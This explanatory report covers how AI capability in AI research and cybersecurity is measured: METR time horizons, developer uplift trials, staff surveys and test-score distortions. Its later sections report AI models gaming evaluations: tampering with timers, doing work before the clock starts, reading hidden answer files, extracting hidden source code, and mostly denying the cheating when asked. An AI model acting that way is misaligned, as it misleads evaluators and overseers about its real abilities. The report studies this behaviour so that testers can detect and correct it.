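# How far AI has advanced in autonomous AI research and cybersecurity, and whether outside checks can confirm it

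## What would it take to know how capable an AI system is?

Capability evaluation means finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. AI companies evaluate their models before release, and independent testers and academics also evaluate them. Much of this work now concerns the ability to do AI research, which would let AI systems help build their successors, and the ability to attack computer networks. Companies, their staff and their users report that recent systems can do a great deal of both with little help. The evidence for these reports ranges from careful experiments to brief good experiences with a new tool.

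### From a claim to a test

The sentence "this model can do a researcher's job" contains more than one claim, because a researcher's job includes quite different sorts of tasks. Making a training program run faster is a *verifiable task*, which means a computer can score the result automatically, in this case by timing the program. Answering a new research question is an *open-ended task*, which means an expert has to judge whether the answer is any good.

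Models tend to do better on verifiable tasks, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes to how they are trained. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and developers find it hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

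A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an *agent*, a model that takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a command line. They do this by wrapping it in a *harness*, the software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and the survey lists how much each contributes as one of the field's open measurement problems.

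*Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. METR, for instance, tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks before its main test, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. If a tester puts too little effort into elicitation, the score may understate the model's ability.

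*Uplift* is the change in a person's or team's output caused by using AI. It differs from what an AI agent can do alone. A system might double a researcher's output and still be unable to finish a project without that researcher.

A claim about capability also has to include a success rate, and the right rate depends on the use. An attacker who can try a hundred times unnoticed may need only one success. A company that lets an agent edit its live customer database needs a success rate much closer to 100%.

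Measuring an AI system's capability against people's also depends on which people are chosen. For comparison, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project could be much faster.

The claim "This model can break into a company" is also incomplete without its conditions, because the same model could succeed under some and fail under others. The conditions include whether anyone is watching the company's network, whether the agent starts from the public internet or with a stolen password, and how many attempts and how much computing time it gets.

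Before testing Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) set down two claims to assess. The first was that using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic. The second was that AI had already dramatically accelerated that work while Anthropic was developing the model. The word "dramatically" still leaves room for argument. Tests of the finished model help assess the first claim, but the second requires evidence about the company's work during the model's development.

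### Kinds of evidence

*Perceived capability* is what users, staff or developers believe a system can do, based on their own experience. *Demonstrated capability* is what observers have seen a system do under conditions that others can inspect. *External validation* is a check of a capability claim that relies on people or events outside the developer's control.

Impressions are the easiest evidence for a developer to get, since its own staff are often the first users. They cover months of real work and situations that no test designer would think of, but they rarely show what would have happened without the AI. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, cite a survey in which 32 percent of respondents said that their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Malo and colleagues point out that those answers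 do not establish how much spending the agents displaced or whether the home-made tools are reliable.

A developer's own tests produce scores instead of relying on people's recollections, and they can cover a model before anyone outside has access to it. But the developer picks the tasks and decides what to publish. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It drew on its internal set of evaluations, and outsiders have to take that choice of tests largely on trust.

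Controlled experiments add a comparison group. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Random assignment prevented more skilled participants from choosing the better model. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what runs with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot covered only one verifiable task. It also compared two AI models, so the result does not measure the uplift from using AI over using none.

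In an outside test, people who do not work for the developer choose the tasks and run them. This guards against choosing tasks that make the model look good, but outside testers have less time and access than the developer. METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with 10 business days of access through the API, which lets other software query the model. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

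Real tasks include difficulties that tidy tests leave out, such as vague instructions and unwritten standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Real tasks still provide limited evidence, because they are few and specific to one workplace, and another grader might mark them differently. The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is a flaw that an agent finds in working software and the maintainers confirm.

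In an outside audit, independent people examine a company's internal records. The audit can reveal facts that no test of a model would, such as how fast research is moving, but the public may have to accept the auditor's word. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers.

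### The time horizon

Scores from different tests do not combine into a measure that a layperson can picture. The best-known solution is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR has updated it since.

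METR first pays professionals to attempt each task and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The task set used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that about four people typically attempted each task, and that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

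Agents then attempt each of the same tasks six times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark from human performance. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks rated at eight hours each, an agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and rescore runs where they find it.

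With passes, fails and human times in hand, METR fits a curve for each model:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *p(t)* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the fraction *t/h* is 1, so the chance is one half whatever the value of *b*. (METR (2026) writes the curve as a logistic function of *b*(log *h* − log *t*), which comes to the same thing.)

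Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1. On a 2-hour task, *t/h* is 1/4 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. On a 32-hour task, *t/h* is 4 and the chance is 1/5, or 20%. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/b}$$

The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*), or 2 hours in the example. If *h* stays at 8 hours and *b* is 2, the 80% horizon rises to 4 hours and success on 32-hour tasks drops to about 6%. This second model has the same 50% horizon as the first but is much more reliable on short tasks. In METR's March 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about an hour at 80%.

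A model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. METR refitted the Opus 4.6 data as though the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including the few it had failed, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures on trivial tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, though it is often misread as the time an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

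The horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, partly because models see screens poorly. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount also does not always require the same improvement in capability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length were for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

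A more basic problem arises when a model passes nearly every task. To find where the curve crosses 50%, a tester needs some tasks that the model mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. Suppose a test's hardest tasks are 31 tasks of 16 hours each, and *b* is 1. A model with a 100-hour horizon would pass about 27 of them, and a model with a 200-hour horizon would pass about 29. That difference could easily be luck, so a tester could not tell the two models apart, and any horizon estimate would come mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

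METR has run into this problem repeatedly. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). By February, it described the larger collection as nearly saturated (METR 2026). The newsletter Understanding AI pointed to the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, which ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. METR then added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

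The obvious solution is to use longer tasks, which METR added in the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Human times become less reliable as tasks get longer, though, because fewer people will finish a week-long task. In March, METR calculated that 80% of its estimated lengths for tasks without human timings fell within a factor of four of the true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in human times affects METR's estimates of model horizons. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise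 or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. The estimated pace of improvement is therefore more reliable than the estimated level of any one model.

### Capability thresholds

A system's level of capability matters because companies have committed to stronger safety measures, such as tighter security or a restricted release, when a system reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of ability set in advance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have these thresholds for both AI research and cybersecurity. Anthropic has them for AI research but has no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting thresholds before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

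How capable an AI model is already affects who can use it. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms because of how powerful it was. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

A single good demonstration can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but showing that it remains below one requires an upper bound on what it can do, and testers are increasingly unable to establish one. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from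 Anthropic. With Opus 5.5, METR did not set out to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

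## How far do users' impressions of AI's help differ from measured results?

Testing how well people judge the help they get from AI requires both their impressions and a measurement of the same work. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had collected both from the same people, its own randomised trial from early 2025. Programmers have far better tools now, so the trial is out of date as a test of AI, but it is still useful evidence of how well people judge AI's help.

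### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

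Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Some earlier studies had measured output by counting lines of code or finished tasks. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because it tends to write longer code and developers may split one job into several. METR avoided this by having developers define the tasks before the coin toss.

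Where the coin allowed AI, developers could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens. The trial covered 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR defined the effect of AI as a percentage change in time:

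$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI barred}} - 1$$

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. On a job that takes two hours without AI, this would mean thinking they had finished in 1 hour 36 minutes when they had needed about 2 hours 23 minutes.

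Outside experts made even less accurate forecasts. METR described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and many hours of using the tools barely changed their minds.

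The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. The confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% slower. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

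- The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said that AI coped badly with them.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.
- Its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it wrote.
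- Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it cost them time.

The evidence counted against six other explanations, including cheating, weak models and the choice of statistical method. It was unclear on the remaining ten. One of these was that developers accepted working more slowly with AI because it was easier, and some did say that it took less effort. If so, they may have remembered the easier work as taking less time, though METR did not test that. Another was that developers did not use the models well enough. They had the models generate relatively little text, and more skilful use might have helped.

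The trial found that AI slowed down developers working on projects they knew well, but this does not show that it slows programmers down in general. METR warned at the time that people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might gain a lot. The 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is harder to attribute to the setting, because they were judging their own work in familiar projects. But only 16 people took part, and nobody has measured whether the gap is as large with current tools.

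### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The results cover more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
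|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

The minus signs have caused confusion, partly because METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%". The number is a change in completion time, so the returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time when they could use AI. The estimate for these developers had moved by 37 percentage points, from 19% more time in the original study to 18% less in the follow-up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, nevertheless calls it "essentially unchanged", which would be right if both figures were slowdowns.

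Both new confidence intervals include zero, and METR puts little weight on the estimates. It thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data is only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

Many developers no longer wanted a coin flip to decide whether they could use AI, and more of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers another reason to decline. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

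This is *selection bias*, which occurs when the people and tasks in a study differ from those outside it in a way that affects the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI would cut eight to 3.6 hours each and the other two to one hour each, saving 23% of the total time. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

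METR therefore considers its estimates likely lower bounds on the true speed-up, but other problems make this uncertain. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work was not always equivalent.

METR has proposed several new designs, each with a drawback. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade people to go without AI, but they cover less of people's ordinary work. Randomly assigning people instead of tasks would prevent participants from withholding tasks, but heavy AI users would be even less likely to sign up for a trial in which they might get no AI at all. Giving everyone the same task also prevents withholding, but it makes the experiment less realistic. METR's pilot used a fixed task and compared Fable 5 with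 Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI.

The more people depend on AI, the harder it becomes to measure their work without it. Surveys avoid this problem by asking respondents to imagine working without AI, but the developers in the 2025 trial got that judgement wrong.

### Value and speed

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians for March 2026 ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When it asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median answer was 3 times.

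AI can increase the speed of work more than its value, partly because people take on work they would never have done by hand. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI. If the site would have taken 30 times as long without AI, or 120 hours, and AI did not affect the other 36 hours of work, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours by hand, 3.9 times as long. But the academic would not have spent 120 hours on the site. If it was worth only as much to them as 8 hours of ordinary work, the week produced 44 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, or 1.1 times as much as a week without AI.

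People can honestly give different answers about how much AI helps, depending on whether they estimate how long their current tasks would have taken without it or how much the extra work was worth. The value of the extra work is more relevant to the pace of AI research, but respondents find it harder to estimate.

METR doubts that the gains in value are as large as respondents said. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking this is because staff learned caution from the 2025 trial, but they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

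METR also looked closely at the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two others and lacked the information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or output than in value.

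The sample may also be unrepresentative. METR found many respondents through its staff's professional networks and public directories, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer. The answers to two questions about value also differed noticeably when they should have matched.

The respondents' estimate for March 2025 is another reason for doubt. They remembered a gain of 1.3 times, which METR notes is in line with what developers in its first trial perceived at about that time, but that trial measured a slowdown. The agreement between the survey and those earlier perceptions is therefore no evidence that the 1.3 figure is right. It may still be right for the survey's respondents, who were different people doing different work.

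METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. This is consistent with the tools being very useful, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and partly because most of the value of a worker's output goes to the employer.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

AI companies survey their own staff, whose work bears directly on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling) and a mean of 152% (about 2.5 times their output without it). Earlier surveys, which focused mainly on the heaviest users, produced higher figures.

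That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. A survey of individual productivity and an estimate of the company's overall speed can differ this much even if both are honest, for reasons given in the next part.

The Opus 4.6 survey mainly asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its harness and tools. Of the 16 respondents, eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with the five who had given positive answers, some of whom had also said things that seemed to contradict them. All five had been using an easier or different standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection, so Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16. It was right to check, since the follow-up changed the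 meaning of almost a third of the answers. But Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven negative answers, and rechecking only the positive ones could only lower the count.

In April, Anthropic reported a much larger figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff estimated their productivity relative to having no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about four times. METR says the survey polled 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It suspects that respondents were thinking about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would inflate their answers in the same way as in the example of the academic's website.

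Anthropic said it took the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported seriously, but did not believe its research was moving four times as fast, because new ideas need testing at scale, which takes computing power as well as people. It estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast as a result, and that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported.

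In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic looked into each case and concluded that early claims of large wins due to AI "have not held up". The contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In others, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only on positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that staff had overlooked.

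A separate survey of 18 staff asked whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had before, but did not hold any this time.

### If the fourfold gain were real

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assumes the claim is true and works out what would follow. Under its strict definition of productivity, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all its AI tools but its staff could do four hours of work in every hour. This speedup would apply to meetings, planning and thinking as well as coding.

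Redwood then estimates how such a gain would affect AI progress. It assumes that about two thirds of progress comes from research and one third from using more computing power to train models. Research itself needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If *L* is how many times faster people work, and *C* is how many times more computing power they have for experiments, then

$$\text{speed of AI progress} = \frac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45} + \frac{1}{3}$$

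With *L* at 4 and *C* unchanged at 1, research goes about 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. That is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration. If Redwood's writer came to believe it, their median estimate of the time until AI matches humans at AI research and development would fall from five years to about two and a half.

The writer thinks this is very unlikely and guesses that the real gain at Anthropic is about 1.55 times. They object that Anthropic published a number with such radical implications but gave almost no details about the question or how carefully people had answered it. Anthropic later included a longer staff survey about Mythos Preview in the report it published with Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi summarised the answers in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*: staff were split close to 50/50 on whether the model would manage ambiguous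 week-long tasks, and most did not expect it to fully replace an entry-level researcher.

Redwood Research also disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling the rate of progress would take ten times the reported uplift, or about a 40-fold gain. Redwood's formula requires a gain of only about 5.3-fold. Redwood understands that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8-fold. If Anthropic was using "productivity" in Redwood's sense, it was assuming that extra labour helps far less than either model implies, which would make its safety threshold look much further away than it would under those models.

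Redwood's formula is also a rough guess, and its result depends heavily on the exponent used for labour. The post calls exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible". A fourfold gain in labour speed would speed up AI progress by only 1.3 times with the lower exponent, but by 2.1 times with the higher one, which is past Anthropic's threshold. So even if staff productivity were known exactly, it would be unclear whether a company had crossed that threshold.

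### Bottlenecks

A person can sincerely report fourfold help and still get much less than four times as much done. Suppose that AI makes 60% of someone's work four times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged. Work that used to take one day now takes 0.4 of a day for the unchanged part and 0.6/4, or 0.15, for the rest. The whole becomes 1/(0.4 + 0.15), or 1.8 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*,

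$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If *f* stays at 60%, AI must make that part of the work six times faster to double the overall speed. Even if AI did that part instantly, the overall speed would rise only 2.5 times, because the other 40% would still take as long as before. For Redwood's guess of 1.55 times to be right, AI would need to make a little under half of the work four times faster. If the gain in labour is 1.8 times, Redwood's central formula gives AI progress about 1.26 times as fast.

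People are especially likely to miss this when they have just received a new model. They first think of the tasks that used to fill their days and now take minutes, and they may not yet have noticed what is slowing them down instead.

Averaging across staff creates a similar problem. In a project with two equally long stages, AI might make the person on the first stage 10 times faster and the person on the second 1.6 times faster. The geometric mean of their answers would be 4, but the project would be only about 2.8 times faster, because the second stage would take up most of the remaining time.

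AI can also lengthen the work it doesn't speed up, because colleagues have more code to review. *Vibe Coding* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers that fit this pattern. By May 2026 individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. In the 60% example, if extra reviewing lengthened the work AI doesn't speed up from 0.4 of a day to 0.5, the overall speed-up would fall from 1.8 times to about 1.5.

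In June 2026, Anthropic said that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, but that the gain was concentrated in carrying out engineering and much less evident in research judgement. The company judged that the total effect was well short of doubling the pace of progress.

The formula may underestimate gains over longer periods, because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A company can move people from fast stages to slow ones. It can also replace slow work with fast work, for example by running many quick experiments instead of deliberating over which one to try. Either change eases the bottleneck and moves the overall gain closer to what individuals report. Measuring how far a company has adapted in this way requires evidence about the pace of its research, which staff surveys cannot provide. METR set out to examine that pace in its October 2026 audit at Anthropic.

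## What makes a test score higher or lower than the real capability?

Test scores can be wrong even though they don't depend on anyone's memory of how long a job used to take. Some errors make a model look more capable than it is, and others hide an ability it has. The same test can have both kinds of error, and they may not cancel out.

### Memorised answers

Models learn from huge amounts of public text, which may include the answers to a test, a problem called *contamination*. A model that recalls an answer can pass without being able to solve a similar problem it has never seen. SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real bugs in public software, is vulnerable because the original fixes are public too. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of SWE-bench passes come from leaked answers or tests that accept wrong fixes.

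Contamination, where a model has already seen a test's solutions in training, can make its score higher than its real capability. The CIFAR speedrun study of July 2026 ran into this problem while testing whether AI agents could beat a human record. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small images, and the speedrun's aim is to train a program to classify 94% of them correctly, as fast as possible, on one A100 chip. The experimenters found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised an earlier record-holding program in full, and that Claude Fable 5 had memorised the current one. If the models had started from a basic program, they could have appeared to invent improvements they only remembered, so the experimenters gave each model a record-holding program at the start. They acknowledge that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may still have remembered ideas from the current record-holding program.

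Training on tasks similar to those in a test can also raise the score. The topics of many METR tasks are public. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could lengthen a model's time horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests, which supplied most of METR's six tasks lasting two to four hours. The model would improve at those contests, but its longer time horizon would suggest a more general improvement.

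Test makers usually keep tasks private and replace them often. This protects against leaked answers better than against training on similar tasks, because a developer can still guess what kind of task a test contains.

### Reward hacking

A model can also raise its score by exploiting how the test is scored, and the CIFAR study measured how much difference this made. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs of up to 100 million tokens. Only Fable 5 beat the record of 1.98 seconds. The other two could not, so they started from the previous record program, which took 2.59 seconds. They cut its measured time by about 23%, mostly by shortening a training schedule that the experimenters had padded to make sure the program reached 94%.

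The study's timer showed Fable 5 beating the record by 22.0%. The experimenters then removed the gaming from its best run and timed the result 200 times, which left a gain of 7.6% and a time of 1.828 seconds. Fable 5 achieved this gain by training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. The technique is standard on a larger image collection, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR record attempts.

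Other time savings came from tricks. Fable 5 did some of the work before the clock started, which would have brought its time down to 1.766 seconds. It also made the program sleep for 60 untimed seconds to let the chip cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds. All three models tried to change what the timer measured, but Fable 5 did so more often and more ingeniously. It often turned to tricks after finishing its legitimate work, when the harness automatically prompted it to keep improving. A generous budget can therefore reveal more of a model's ability but also lead to more cheating.

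Reward hacking can inflate cybersecurity scores just as much. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 *capture-the-flag tasks*, security puzzles that require finding a hidden string in a deliberately weakened system. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. They cheated by looking up published solutions online or reading the hidden string from the test's own files. The strictest prompt, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and in four cases a prompt against cheating increased it.

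Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated, and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Testers instead read transcripts, rescore runs and repair the tasks. In its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to hack or wrongly scored.

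Even when testers catch the cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
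|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating attempts as successes inflates the score. Counting them as failures, METR's usual method, can make the score too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not treat any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

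### Selective tasks and attempts

A score can accurately reflect how well a model does the tasks in a test and still mislead people about how well it would do a job. Testers prefer verifiable tasks because they are easy to run many times. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so tests tend to draw on the kind of work that models have practised most.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Testers can correct for this gap by including open-ended tasks and paying experts to grade them, but the expense limits how many they can include.

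Reporting only the best of many attempts also raises a score. If a model has a probability *p* of passing a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that passes 20% of the time will pass at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.

In some runs of the CIFAR study, Fable 5 exploited this effect by repeatedly submitting near-identical copies of its program to try to get a faster machine. The experimenters calculated that selecting fast machines could cut the program's time from 1.766 to 1.726 seconds without improving the program. They prevented this by using one type of machine and averaging the times over many machines of that type. For tests that a model passes or fails, the equivalent is to report the average success rate and the number of attempts.

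### Harness, effort and budget

Many tests underestimate a model because of the software around it, called the harness. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3% after two changes to how the harness handled its memory.

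The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. With this harness, the model needed a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

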